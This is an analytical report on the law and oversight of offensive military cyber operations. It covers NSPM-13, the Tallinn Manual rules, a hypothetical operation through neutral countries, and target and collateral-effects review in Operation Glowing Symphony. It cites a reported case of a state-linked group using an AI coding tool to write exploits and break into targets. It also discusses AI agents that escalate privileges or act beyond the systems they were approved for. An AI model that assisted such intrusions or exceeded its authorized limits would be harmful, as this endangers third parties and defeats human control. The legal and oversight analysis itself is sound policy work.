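In 2018, US forces disrupted internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" that had spread disinformation around the 2016 election. CyberScoop calls the operation perhaps the most famous use of the new authorities.

The target closely fits the active-defense provision. The provision names Russia as one of four countries and expressly covers election influence, and cutting off a connection clearly counts as disruption. However, the Internet Research Agency was nominally a private company, so the provision would cover it only if its work was part of a Russian state campaign. The President decides whether it was, and a commander then acts on that decision.

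Ney discusses a very similar case without naming the agency: disrupting a foreign government's ability to post covert messages in the guise of Americans. This raises a constitutional problem because the First Amendment protects Americans' right to receive information as well as their right to speak. He thinks such an operation can be lawful. His lawyers would ask whether it targets the foreign actors or the information itself, whether it can be neutral about content, and whether the target is abroad and tied to a foreign government. Cutting an organization's internet access does well on these criteria because it blocks the staff's ordinary internet use as well as their propaganda, while deleting selected posts would do worse.

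Operators can cut off one office's internet access by disabling the office's own equipment or by interfering with its internet provider. Interfering with the provider may also affect other customers, and an authorization to "disrupt internet access at the target" would not by itself rule that out. Someone has to choose the method in advance or leave the choice to the operators.

The Solarium co-chairs wrote in a letter that the new policies were "reportedly" used with great effect against Russian influence operations in 2018 and 2020. They had helped write the law they were praising, and they wrote the letter to argue against changing NSPM-13. Disrupting a connection shows that the forces could act in time, but it is much weaker evidence that fewer Americans saw the propaganda or that Russia tried less hard afterwards.

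### The risk of escalation

Critics of the 2018 approach worry that a rival may read frequent intrusions as preparation for war, or escalate in response. Before 2018, US officials often compared offensive cyber operations to nuclear weapons and therefore wanted the President to approve them. Lin thinks this comparison is wrong in most cases, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas a cyber operation can be barely noticeable and the attacker has considerable control over the size of its effect. He would keep presidential approval for operations with strategically significant effects.

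Even people who agree on policy dispute how great the risk is. Jacquelyn Schneider, Lin's colleague at the Hoover Institution, has argued that cyber operations carry little risk of escalation and that restraining norms are starting to take hold. Lin disagrees with much of her argument. Corn told DefenseScoop that officials had become better at judging the risk over the past ten years, though he still found the legal thresholds for responding in cyberspace unclear. Ney warned that even when US lawyers conclude that an operation involves no use of force, the target state may see it differently.

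The record since 2018 gives the defenders some support, because many operations have taken place and none is publicly known to have led to war. But the operations and many of the responses are secret, so the record may omit near misses.

Standing authority also creates a risk that officials will overlook the combined effect of many operations. Section 1636 covers foreign attacks based on their effects "individually or in aggregate", but section 395 has officials rate US operations one at a time. A hundred disruptions could each have a low probability of retaliation and still look like a campaign to the target state, and no single rating would show it. The problem gets worse as operations become cheaper and faster, which is what a military would want AI agents for.

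### Third countries and the 2022 revision

Adversaries often work from servers in countries friendly to the United States, so a US operation against them may take place partly in an ally's networks. The ally may regard this as a breach of its sovereignty. Its agencies may also be watching the server, and the operation could ruin their work.

According to CyberScoop, the State Department and other agencies objected that NSPM-13 gave too little weight to diplomacy, human rights and private infrastructure abroad. The original memorandum largely prevented the State Department from notifying the countries concerned. The agencies had already argued about such notifications in 2016, during the operation against the Islamic State's media.

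In the spring of 2022 the Biden administration prepared to change this. Lin, drawing on a *Washington Post* story, writes that the Pentagon could previously override a State Department objection without explaining why and without the White House knowing. The main change would require the Pentagon to keep both the State Department and the White House informed of its reasons for going ahead. The State Department would also gain more say over whether and how the United States notified third countries.

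Supporters of NSPM-13 resisted even this. The Solarium co-chairs warned Biden that any weakening of the policy would signal to adversaries that the United States was less willing to use its capabilities. One of them, Representative Mike Gallagher, was especially concerned about other agencies intervening once an operation was under way. Cyber Command's work against Russia during the invasion of Ukraine also strengthened the Pentagon's case, although CyberScoop's source for these "good wins" was anonymous and gave no examples.

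By November 2022 the Pentagon had mostly prevailed, keeping key parts of its 2018 powers, according to CyberScoop's sources. In return, the White House would receive details of plans "well in advance", and agencies could raise concerns through a "documented dispute resolution process". CyberScoop initially overstated the revision's progress, then corrected its story to say that the text had gone to Biden for review but he had not yet signed it.

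These changes affect who is told of a plan and who can object to it, but apparently do not change the definition of permitted operations. They also assume that the plan names the countries involved. The State Department can object to an operation through country B only if someone has told it that B is involved. If the operators or an AI agent discover a useful router in B partway through the operation, it is too late for advance notice, and they have to stop and ask unless B was already approved.

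### Publishing which operations need the President

Lin wanted the government to publish more detail or examples of which operations the President must approve and which the Pentagon may approve itself. He thought the argument over whether the White House or the Pentagon should hold the power missed the point. He gave nuclear command and control as one example, and would require the President's approval for operations against space systems only if those systems also served nuclear command. He accepted that others might require the President's approval for different operations, as long as the public could see which ones required it. Schneider viewed the risks differently but also wanted clarity about what the Pentagon may do on its own authority.

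Adversaries would learn from a published list which of their systems the Pentagon can attack without asking the President. The government could limit what they learn by publishing only the categories it reserves and keeping the terms of the delegations secret. Operators would need the more detailed version in any case.

### The review since 2025

Calls for looser rules returned in Trump's second term. In May 2025 Katie Sutton, the nominee for the Pentagon's top cyber policy post, told senators that the 2018 authorities, including NSPM-13, needed review because of the speed of attacks and the coming effects of AI. In June Representative Don Bacon, who chaired the House subcommittee on military cyber operations, complained that "our own rules of engagement are holding us back" against China.

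Tom Wingfield, a former Pentagon cyber official, suggested to DefenseScoop that AI could help with oversight. Commanders could "build in limitations" and see more of what was happening, instead of relying on "clunky 20th century techniques for reporting and waiting for permission". He also said that each operation needs less supervision as forces get better at identifying the right target, reaching it and containing the knock-on effects. By that standard, an AI agent would need a record of contained effects, not just speed, to justify a looser authorization.

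Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported in December 2025, citing four unnamed people, that the White House planned to re-examine NSPM-13 while carrying out its new cyber strategy. The sources cautioned that some of the plans could change. The White House released the seven-page strategy in March 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026). The next month Sutton, by then in office, said a separate Pentagon cyber strategy was on the way.

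There appears to be no public report of a finished revision. In August 2026, the law-firm analysis *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* still used NSPM-13, from August 2018, as its point of comparison for how offensive operations are reviewed and approved. This suggests the 2018 framework remained the known reference point, but a law firm might not know of a classified amendment. It is also unclear whether Biden's changes took effect and, if so, whether they survived.

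## The Tallinn Manual's limits on cyber operations

Approval under NSPM-13 gives American officials permission to proceed under American law, but the states whose networks they enter can still object under international law. Lawyers on both sides are likely to cite the Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017.

### A restatement by experts

After Estonia moved a Soviet-era war memorial out of the center of Tallinn in 2007, hackers disrupted networks across the country. Some governments doubted that international law applied to such events. In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research institution in Tallinn, invited a group of independent lawyers to work out how it applied. Their *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) had 95 rules, mostly about war. A second group added peacetime law, and the 2017 edition has 154 rules.

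*Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* gives the opinions of the two groups of experts on the law as it stood in June 2016. The project's director, the law professor Michael Schmitt, explains in the introduction that it is not an official document. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organizations commented on drafts, but only unofficially.

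Each rule in the Manual is a short statement that every expert in the responsible group accepted as customary international law, unless it expressly refers to a treaty. Customary law arises when states act consistently and believe that the law obliges them to. The Manual itself is not binding, but if the experts were right, the customary law that a rule states binds nearly every state. The commentary below each rule gives its legal basis and records where the experts disagreed. They often agreed on a rule's wording but not on its scope, so citing only the rule can make the law look more settled than it is. The 2017 edition renumbered all the rules, so a rule's number depends on the edition cited. The proportionality rule, for example, was Rule 51 and is now Rule 113.

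Governments could settle many of the disagreements but have reasons not to. Schmitt (2017) points out in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law* that a permissive reading of the law gives a state's own operators more freedom but its networks less legal protection. The Obama administration condemned Russia's hack of the Democratic National Committee without calling it unlawful. Schmitt thinks officials understood that if they accused Russia of violating sovereignty, the same charge would apply to similar American operations.

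A third edition is under way. CCDCOE invited experts to propose revisions in light of what states have since said and done, and Schmitt is again the director, according to the University of Reading. In September 2026, the law professor Rain Liivoja still used the 2017 edition as his reference in the *CyCon 2026 Series* of the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US military academy at West Point. He considered treaty reform unrealistic for now, which leaves the law to develop through national positions and military guidance.

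### Peacetime: sovereignty, intervention and force

Rule 4 forbids states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory. The experts agreed that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage in that territory. They also agreed that causing a loss of function sometimes violates sovereignty, but did not agree on how serious the loss must be. Interfering with a task that belongs to government, such as running an election, can violate sovereignty even if it damages nothing. States have still not agreed on the criteria or threshold for deciding when a remote operation violates sovereignty, according to *Scenario 20*, one of CCDCOE's worked legal cases.

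States also disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule. CCDCOE's *Scenario 23* treats it as one, so a state that breaches it is legally responsible. On the opposing view, sovereignty is a principle that explains other rules but prohibits nothing by itself. France's 2019 statement of position treats sovereignty as a strict rule, under which another state's unauthorized entry into French systems may by itself be a breach. The United Kingdom rejects a separate rule of sovereignty. Its attorney general argued in 2018 that international law prohibits cyber operations below the level of force only if they amount to intervention.

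Rule 66 defines intervention as coercing another state in matters that international law leaves to it, such as its choice of government. Changing the vote count in a foreign election would qualify, but secretly copying a ministry's email would not, because it coerces nobody. Rule 32 adds that peacetime espionage does not in itself violate international law, though the method used may. The disagreement between France and Britain about entry therefore applies to espionage as well.

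Rules 68 and 69 deal with the use of force. The experts agreed that an operation that causes injury or physical damage is a use of force. They could not agree on a test for other operations, so they listed factors that a state might consider. Only the gravest uses of force are "armed attacks", which permit a response in self-defense under Rule 71, although the United States treats any use of force as an armed attack. Whether an operation is an armed attack depends on its "scale and effects", a standard that Schmitt calls accurate as law but of little practical use.

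International law also excuses some otherwise unlawful acts, including cyber operations, when a state takes them as countermeasures to make another state comply with its obligations. Under Rules 6 and 7, a state that learns of seriously harmful cyber operations from its territory must do what it reasonably can to end them. If it could act but chooses not to, the injured state may take countermeasures. The injured state may not do so if the first state tries and fails or lacks the technical means, because that state has not breached its duty.

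In the invented example, State A should therefore tell country C about the command server before disabling it. C's answer, or its silence, may decide whether the operation is lawful. Because State A can ask before the operation begins, this is one of the few points that an authorization can settle completely. The excuse does not extend to the router in country B, because country B has done nothing to State A.

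### When an operation counts as an attack

In an armed conflict, most limits on targeting apply only to an "attack". Rule 92 defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Indirect harm counts if it is foreseeable. Opening a dam's gates by remote control is an attack if people drown downstream, even though the dam is undamaged.

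The experts disagreed on whether a computer is "damaged" when it merely stops working. A majority held that it is if restoring it requires replacing physical components. They were divided over operations that force the owner to reload the operating system or that delete data a system needs to work. The experts agreed that a temporary denial of service that causes only inconvenience is not an attack.

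States have since taken positions across the same range, as the national statements in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* show. Israel requires physical damage. France counts a system as attacked when it stops providing its service, even temporarily, if the adversary has to act to restore it. Costa Rica counts any disabling, "temporary or permanent, reversible or not". The following table applies these positions to three ways of stopping the command server for 72 hours, assuming nobody is hurt and nothing else breaks.

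| Method | Israel | The Manual's experts | France | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the server with traffic, then stop | Not an attack | Not an attack, if it causes only inconvenience | Apparently not, since nobody has to repair anything | Apparently an attack |
| Encrypt its files, so that the enemy has to rebuild it | Not an attack | No agreement | An attack | An attack |
| Corrupt a component's built-in software, so that someone has to replace the part | Probably not, unless this is physical damage | An attack, for a majority | An attack | An attack |

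Other positions are harder to apply. The United Kingdom asks whether an operation has effects the same as or similar to those of a physical attack. The United States lists considerations, including whether the effects are "kinetic or non-kinetic". Italy counts disruption of critical infrastructure but otherwise requires more than minimal physical damage. A lawyer could defend either answer on the second row under the British or American approach.

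A narrow definition of "attack" gives civilians less protection. Schmitt notes that operations against civilian systems are lawful if they are not attacks and no other prohibition applies. Ireland objects that, on a narrow reading, an operation to disable a civilian banking or electricity network might escape the essential rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, also counts disabling a computer as an attack. Israel argues that the law has always required physical damage, which is why jamming and economic sanctions were never considered attacks.

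The treaty text does not settle this. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence", and its drafters could hardly have foreseen a hospital that depends on software. Ireland's argument from the treaty's purpose is strong when the system keeps civilians alive or supplied, but weaker when it is a rented server that is back in service after three days.

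Most of the Manual's experts thought that data is not an "object", because it is intangible, and that deleting civilian data is therefore not in itself an attack on a civilian object. They worried that treating data as an object would forbid common wartime operations, including most psychological operations against civilian information systems. A minority replied that the majority's reading would let a belligerent erase a country's pension records. Schmitt sees merit in both positions and has proposed special protection for data that essential civilian functions depend on, though he admits this is not yet law. Liivoja reports that several states have recently gone further and treat data as an object, at least in some circumstances.

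### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Rule 93 requires belligerents to distinguish between civilian objects and military objectives, and Rule 99 prohibits attacks on civilian objects. Under Rule 100, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

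Soldiers and civilians often use the same computers. Under Rule 101, an object used for both civilian and military purposes is a military objective. Schmitt reads this to include even slight military use. That would make much of the internet targetable, but other rules limit what an attacker may do to it. For example, an attack on shared infrastructure as a whole is indiscriminate when it would be feasible to attack only the part with a military use.

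Rule 113 prohibits an attack expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Harm means death, injury or damage, whether direct or indirect. Irritation, stress and a few hours without email do not count. Whether loss of function counts depends on how a state defines damage, so the disagreement over Rule 92 also affects this rule.

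No formula defines "excessive". Most experts thought that extensive harm is not always excessive, because a large enough military advantage can outweigh it. Slight harm can be excessive when the advantage is trivial. The test is what the attackers expected, or should reasonably have expected, when they made the decision. An attack is not unlawful merely because it causes far more harm than any reasonable person could have foreseen.

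The rules on precautions come closest to telling operators what to do during an operation:

- Rule 114 requires constant care to spare civilians in hostilities generally, including operations that are not attacks. The experts took "constant" to mean that everyone involved must stay aware of the effects throughout, and not only during planning.
- Rule 115 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected.
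- Rule 116 requires a choice of means and methods that avoids or minimizes civilian harm.
- Rule 119 requires those who plan, approve or execute an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the harm would be excessive.

PPD-20 had nothing like Rule 119, which sets out what operators should do when a discovery changes the target's status or the expected harm. The rule doesn't cover other surprises, such as an operator straying into a third country's network or using an unapproved tool, unless they also change one of those two things.

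### The invented example, hop by hop

Suppose that State A is at war with the state that rents the command server, and that countries B and C are neutral.

Taking control of the household router in B is not an attack if the router keeps working. Germany and Costa Rica both say that intrusion alone does not qualify, and Israel defines an attack even more narrowly. If the router fails permanently, whether the takeover was an attack depends on whether the operators should have expected the failure. That may depend on the router's model and software version, which they see only once they reach it. Separately, Rule 151 on neutrality prohibits belligerents from exercising belligerent rights by cyber means in neutral territory. The experts accepted that military traffic may cross the public internet in neutral countries, but taking over a private router is harder to describe as ordinary traffic.

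In peacetime, the French and British approaches differ most clearly over the router, which State A has broken into and reconfigured without harming anyone. On the French approach, this may already violate State B's sovereignty. On the British approach, it violates no rule of international law, because it involves neither coercion nor force. Reconnaissance can't resolve this difference because the disagreement is about the law, not the facts. State A's government therefore has to choose its view before the operation and tell its operators.

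The hosting company's administration console in C is arguably a military objective by use, since it controls the enemy's server. But the people using it are civilians doing their usual work, and disabling it might not give State A any definite military advantage. Rule 102 favors civilian status when there is doubt about an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes. The United States considers that presumption binding only on parties to Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined. The console's status matters little if the operators only pass through it, since they then need no right to attack it.

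What the console can do matters more. If it can switch off one customer's server and leave the others running, State A can feasibly attack only the military part, so crashing the whole physical machine would be indiscriminate. If it can't, State A may have to treat the whole machine as a dual-use object and weigh the harm to the 40 other customers. People outside the company may not know which is true until the operators have opened the console.

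The command server is the easiest target to justify, because the enemy's armed forces use it for military purposes. But it is in neutral C, and Rule 153 lets State A act if C fails to end the enemy's belligerent use of its territory, so State A would normally have to raise the matter with C first, as in peacetime. Whether the shutdown is an attack depends on the method and on State A's legal view, as the table shows. Under the French approach, a peacetime shutdown might violate C's sovereignty. Under the British approach, it would be lawful unless it coerced C or amounted to force.

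The harm from a 72-hour outage depends on how the clinic uses the shared machine. If it stores only old invoices there, the outage is an inconvenience. If doctors use the system to check drug allergies, the outage could injure or kill a patient, and under nearly every state's view, State A would then have to count that harm if it was foreseeable. The operators might learn of the clinic only after the approval, from the customer list on the console. They would then have to reconsider proportionality and stop if the expected harm had become excessive. An operator who avoids reading the list doesn't escape this duty, because reading it is a feasible way to check.

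Medical systems also have special protection under Rule 132, which requires belligerents to respect and protect the computers, networks and data that form an integral part of medical units' work. But Liivoja cautions that not every medical facility qualifies, and an operator can't tell from a server's name whether a clinic does. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem that would mark protected systems in a form that software can read, and an attacker could check for it without revealing the check. The CCDCOE tested the emblem in an exercise in 2025. If it were widely adopted, a nearly mechanical check could establish whether a system is protected, which is now one of the hardest facts to determine during an intrusion.

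### Whether existing law is enough for AI

Lawyers who discussed AI-enabled operations in 2025 mostly concluded that existing law applies to such operations without change. Major Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, reports in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that a September 2025 panel expected states' obligations to become more complex but not different. The panel's reasoning follows from the definition of attack, because if an operation's consequences decide whether it is an attack, it may not matter whether a person or an AI system carried it out.

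Participants in a November 2025 workshop were more divided, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). Some thought AI changes the speed and scale of operations but not the kinds of effects they have. Others thought the technology was moving too fast for firm conclusions and wanted lawyers to revisit theirs as it develops.

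Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, call existing law structurally inadequate. They scored eleven past state operations for human control, and all fell below their proposed threshold. They describe both the scores and the threshold as illustrative, so the result is weak evidence of how well anyone controlled those operations. Their legal argument is better. They accept that a state is responsible for what its armed forces' software does, whether or not a person chose each action, but argue that autonomy disrupts the responsibility of individuals.

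Both camps think a state is responsible for what its AI agent does, but they disagree about whether it is enough for the law to prohibit a result when no person may have decided on the step that caused it.

### Who makes the proportionality judgment

The rules on precautions address people who plan, approve, decide on or execute attacks. An AI agent can estimate how many customers an outage will affect, but it can't bear legal responsibility for deciding that the harm is acceptable. The 2025 panel concluded that people who use AI must therefore think earlier and more often about how it could go wrong. It added that commanders must watch for signs that a system is behaving in unintended ways and decide in real time whether its use is still lawful.

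Speed makes that difficult. Commanders need take only feasible precautions, and the workshop participants noted that less is feasible when events move quickly, so it may sometimes be reasonable to rely on an AI system's output without checking it. They also worried that people would get into the habit of not checking, even when they had time. But a commander who chose a fast agent over a slower team helped create the shortage of time, and that choice probably should not lower the standard of care.

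Suppose State A's commander gives an agent the single goal of disabling the command server. The commander can judge at launch what harm to expect if the agent can reach only a few known systems, but has hardly any basis for judging this if the agent can go anywhere on the internet. An attack launched without such a judgment is difficult to defend as reasonable.

Rule 119's duty to cancel applies when something "becomes apparent", but the clinic's name on the customer list may be apparent only to the agent. If nobody is watching, no planner, approver or operator has learned anything that obliges them to stop, so under Rule 119 alone a state would benefit from not looking. Rule 114 largely prevents this, because people who can't learn what their agent has found are not staying aware of its effects. State A could comply by listing in the order the kinds of third-party system at which the agent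 must pause and report, and by having someone available to answer.

In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) use the term "goal-specification granularity" for how much of the operative decision-making is fixed when someone configures and launches a system. They developed it to address when civilian hackers lose their protection from attack, but it also suits military approvals. A commander who fixes the target, method and permitted systems has made a specific judgment, whereas one who fixes only the goal has left the choices that determine civilian harm to the agent.

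### Reviewing a weapon whose methods are not fixed

Rule 110 requires every state to ensure that the cyber weapons it acquires or uses comply with the law of armed conflict. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review new methods of warfare, meaning how they intend to use a weapon. Reviewers mainly ask whether the weapon can distinguish between military and civilian systems in its intended environment. Malware that spreads uncontrollably can pass if it is intended for closed military networks, but the same program could be unlawful on a network with civilian connections.

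The requirement covers less than it may appear to. The Manual defines a cyber weapon in terms of injury and damage, so an agent built only to map networks and find passwords may not be a weapon, even though it might write something destructive an hour later. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war similarly notes that not all cyber capabilities are weapons.

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to break into targets that people had selected. The AI researched and wrote its own code to exploit the weaknesses it found. A lawyer reviewing Claude Code beforehand could have examined a general programming assistant, but not the code it would later write.

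For weapons that troops make in the field, the Manual's experts agreed that a legal officer can satisfy the review requirement by advising the commander who is considering their use. This works for a team that writes one tool and waits for the advice. But an agent may write and discard dozens of scripts in a few minutes, and reviewing each one that could cause damage would remove most of its speed.

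Nayak and colleagues argue that the rules on weapons and weapons reviews were not written with fully autonomous targeting in mind, and that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. States seldom publish any weapons review, so the lack of a public one is little evidence of whether they have reviewed such weapons in secret. Nayak and colleagues propose that states deposit their review findings with the ICRC within 90 days of a system becoming operational.

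A state could instead review the agent together with enforced limits on what it can do, such as a list of reachable networks and a ban on commands that delete data. Reviewers would then only need to establish that no script can get past the limits, rather than predict every script. This requires testing, and the workshop participants warned that the available techniques often can't give commanders much more certainty about an AI system's reliability. A network barrier is easier to test than an agent's judgment, so such a review would be most convincing for limits that software outside the agent enforces. It would be much less convincing for an instruction to avoid excessive harm, because compliance depends on how the agent weighs facts that the reviewers have never seen.

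## Target lists and collateral-effects review in Operation Glowing Symphony

In Operation Glowing Symphony, in November 2016, US Cyber Command broke into accounts that the Islamic State used to run its online media, deleted files and locked the group's staff out. It was the most complex offensive cyber operation the command had conducted until then, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*. PPD-20 was still in force, so the operation gives some idea of how officials applied general limits to particular accounts and servers.

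The National Security Archive, a nongovernmental research institute at George Washington University, and the news site Motherboard obtained many of the planning papers through freedom-of-information requests, but censors had removed most of the techniques, numbers and places. In the briefing slides of U.S. Cyber Command's *Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, for example, the staff recommend the second of several courses of action and report no legal objection to any of the courses, but the censors deleted every description of them. Officers who planned and led the operation filled some of the gaps when they later described it to NPR, the US public radio network, though they had good reason to present the operation as careful and successful.

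### The task force

Orders issued in May and June 2016 created Joint Task Force Ares to develop malware and other tools that could damage or destroy the Islamic State's networks, computers and phones. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, notes that the orders told the task force to coordinate with other forces and with intelligence agencies, but did not limit where it could pursue the group. Creating a task force does not in itself authorize it to act, so the lack of a geographic limit gave it less freedom than it might seem.

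The plan began with a Marine reservist who gave NPR only his first name, Neil. In WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019), he recalls noticing that ISIS managed its worldwide media distribution through just ten core accounts and servers. If the task force took those over, it could disrupt the whole operation at once.

The task force got in partly by phishing, or sending emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or file. Its operators then created other ways in, placed malware on servers and looked for passwords and encryption keys. They did much of this in the spring and summer, months before anyone authorized Glowing Symphony. By the time senior officials debated the operation, the operators probably had much of the access they needed.

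The ten nodes were on servers around the world, outside Syria and Iraq, where US forces were fighting the group. Those servers also held other customers' data.

### From nomination to the target list

The US military uses much the same procedure for cyber targets as for bridges and bunkers. Its general manual on targeting at the time was *JP 3-60*, in the edition of January 2013, which the National Security Archive (2019) discusses alongside Cyber Command's own slides on targeting. A commander sets objectives, the staff develop targets and match them with suitable weapons, the commander approves, forces act, and the staff assess the result before starting again. Within this cycle, a proposed target goes through four steps:

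1. A unit nominates the target and compiles a folder on it, including what it does for the enemy.
2. Intelligence agencies vet it. They check whether the evidence is accurate, for instance whether an account really belongs to one of the group's video editors.
3. The staff and their lawyers validate it, confirming that action against it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.
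4. A board reviews and ranks the candidates, and the commander approves the list.

For Glowing Symphony, a Joint Targeting Coordination Board validated the Islamic State as a military target. Cyber Command then sent its plan to the Department of Justice. Validating an organization does not show that a given account belongs to it, so the operation depended heavily on vetting accounts. The command found this vetting slow and difficult, according to a CyberScoop story in the National Security Archive's files.

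Part of the difficulty was that Cyber Command had to take a target through a second round of vetting and deconfliction even after a regional command had approved it, according to The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal*. Martelle explains in WVTF's *Newly Released Government Documents Detail U.S. Cyberoffensive On ISIS* (2020) that deconfliction means keeping agencies and partner countries from interfering with one another.

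The second round followed an agreement between the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the 2000s. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* argued that the agreement placed unnecessary restrictions on regional commands whose targets had already passed vetting. The complaint is fair about repeated vetting but not about deconfliction, because a regional command may not know that an intelligence agency is collecting intelligence from a server the command wants to shut down.

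### Accounts, servers and functions

US targeting staff sort targets into facilities, individuals, virtual targets, equipment and organizations. Cyber Command slides from shortly after the operation was authorized mention discussions about how to fit networks into this scheme. A propaganda channel is harder to classify than a building because it involves a person, that person's accounts, the software that publishes the videos, and a rented server that may be in another country.

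The task force grouped its targets by person. Each number on its target list stood for a member of the media operation, such as an editor, along with the accounts and network addresses associated with that person. By the day of the operation, the list covered a three-by-seven-foot sheet of paper on the wall.

The parts of a target-list entry go out of date at different speeds. An editor may keep the same job for years, while a network address can pass to another customer in a day. The command had learned from earlier attacks that when it took down a server, the group's communications hubs soon reappeared elsewhere. Its aim was to stop the group from distributing propaganda. An entry that names this function still applies after the group moves, but someone then has to decide whether a newly found server performs it.

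The slides describe the targeting cycle as "optimized for lethal effects" and less suited to nonlethal and temporary ones. They recommend using it only for cyber operations comparable to the use of weapons. The Joint Chiefs also suggested that the cycle had limited usefulness in the 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, but that came out after Glowing Symphony began.

### Restricted and no-strike lists

Under the joint doctrine, a restricted target is a valid military target that forces may act against only under certain conditions, such as limits on the effect or timing, or another agency's agreement. For example, Cyber Command might be allowed to copy files from a server that an intelligence agency is secretly monitoring, but not to shut the server down.

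The no-strike list covers people and things that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Forces may not target them unless they lose that protection, for instance because the enemy uses them for military purposes.

Both lists are easier to apply when each entry has a fixed location. In the invented example, the hostile command server belongs on State A's target list and the clinic's records belong on its no-strike list, but both are on one physical machine in country C. They may share a network address, in which case lists that identify entries only by address could both include it. To separate the two, the entries would have to name the customer accounts or storage areas, which State A might not know until its operators were inside the hosting company's system.

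A no-strike list also covers only what staff have entered on it. Military staff can list a city's hospitals from maps and official records, but no public register shows which commercial servers hold a hospital's data. The unredacted passages of Cyber Command's two assessments mention neither a restricted list nor a no-strike list for Glowing Symphony, but they refer to "target elements approved for action", which suggests that officials approved parts of a target separately and could withhold approval for some.

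### What a review of a shared server has to estimate

For bombs and missiles, US planners start from the weapon's known radius of effect. They draw the affected area around the aim point, look for protected buildings inside it and estimate how many civilians will be there at the time of the strike. If the expected harm is too high, they can switch to a smaller weapon, a different fuze or another time of day.

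Planners cannot estimate the collateral effects of a cyber operation by distance from the target, as they can with a bomb. Deleting a file may not affect anyone using the next storage folder but may stop a business on another continent that reads the file every night. Nor can planners rely on a tool's past results as they can with a bomb's, since the same command may behave differently after a software update. Harm can also begin days later, when somebody tries to open a missing record.

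For a shared server, the collateral-effects review therefore has to cover at least:

- who depends on the machine, including people who are not its customers, such as the clinic's patients
- whether the planned action stays within the target's account or changes software that all the customers share
- how long any loss would last, and whether the owners have backups that work
- how the hosting company will react when it notices, since it may take the whole machine offline to investigate
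- whether a tool left behind could spread, or whether someone else could find and reuse it.

Some practices from planning air strikes carry over to cyber operations. Planners can choose the least harmful method, act when few people are using the system, and send plans with higher expected harm to a more senior official. They also have an advantage over air strike planners, because operators with access can often look through a storage folder before deleting it.

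The planners of Glowing Symphony put its collateral effects estimate (CEE) at "no CEE". For an operation on servers in many countries, this may mean no effects above a set level rather than none at all. Despite the low estimate, the operation still needed approval for a separate reason, which the censors removed. That reason may have been PPD-20's rule on foreign consent, but this is a guess.

### Keeping other customers' data intact

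The released papers give the estimate but not how the planners reached it. The officers outlined the method in interviews. General Tim Haugh, the task force's first deputy commander, told NPR that any server might hold other commercial entities' material, and that his people would touch only "that little sliver of the adversary space". The task force had to convince Defense Department officials and members of Congress that it could be this precise.

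For months, operators ran small trial missions to show that they could attack the Islamic State's material on a server that also contained something vital, like hospital records. Digital forensics specialists identified which files belonged to the group and where they were stored. The successful trials persuaded commanders that the task force could go after the group's material outside Syria and Iraq.

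This is better evidence than a laboratory test, because the operators had to deal with real systems. But the trials themselves put third-party systems at risk. NPR's account doesn't give the number of missions, mention any failures, or explain how anyone checked afterwards that the other customers had lost nothing.

The method of access probably also helped protect other customers' data. According to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*, operators obtained login credentials for the Islamic State's administrator accounts at online hosting sites. Hosting companies normally prevent one customer from deleting another's files, and this restriction would also apply to an operator logged in as the group's administrator, even if the operator misjudged what a folder contained. It would give much less protection where operators had installed malware on the server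 itself, as the task force did on some machines.

An AI agent with the same login would face the same barrier. If it gained access to a more powerful account, as intruders usually try to do, the barrier might no longer apply, and the agent would then have to judge for itself which files belonged to whom.

### The strike package

Besides deconfliction, each offensive mission needed a set of four documents that Cyber Command calls a strike package. Vice's *How US Military Hackers Prepared to Hack the Islamic State* describes slides with the outlines of several of these documents.

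| Document | What officials had to assess | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and technical gain/loss assessment | Whether the operation would gain more than it cost in lost intelligence or exposed tools | Planners rated the chances of detection and of attribution to the United States; censors removed the ratings |
| Political-military assessment | How governments and others would react | Headings for the Islamic State and Middle Eastern countries, for Russia and China, and for "Third Party Host Targets Worldwide" |
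| Legal review | Whether the proposed activities were lawful | The conclusion: no legal objection |
| Concept of operations | What forces would do, to what end, and how they would measure success | The structure, with most of the content removed |

The political-military assessment had to cover each target element, and agencies struggled to finish it on time. The conclusion of "no legal objection" is also less informative than it looks, because it could follow from a careful analysis of each host country or from a general finding that the United States was at war with the group. These would give operators quite different guidance about an unfamiliar server.

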